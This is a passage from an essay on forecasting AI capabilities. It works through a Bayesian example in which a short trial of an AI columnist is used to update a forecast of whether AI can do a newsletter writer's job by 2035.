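Forecasting can still be useful despite these problems. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking a problem into parts and practising on related questions that give feedback. Armstrong adds in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that explicit models do better than expert judgement alone. A forecaster who can't say when models will match people at writing and relating to readers could still predict whether, by a certain month, an AI judge will agree with professional editors on 90% of column pairs. She could then check the result and revise her longer forecast.

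For example, suppose she thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. She gives AI an 80% chance of doing the newsletter writer's job by 2035 if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, so her overall forecast is 50%. She also gives an AI columnist an 80% chance of keeping its readers through a twenty-issue trial next year if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow.

If the AI passes the trial, the chance that progress is fast rises to 80%. Her forecast for 2035 becomes

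0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

If it fails, the same calculation gives 32%. A single trial can therefore change a nine-year forecast a good deal without settling it. How much the forecast should change depends on her estimates of 80% and 20%, which are also guesses, so she should write them down before the trial begins.
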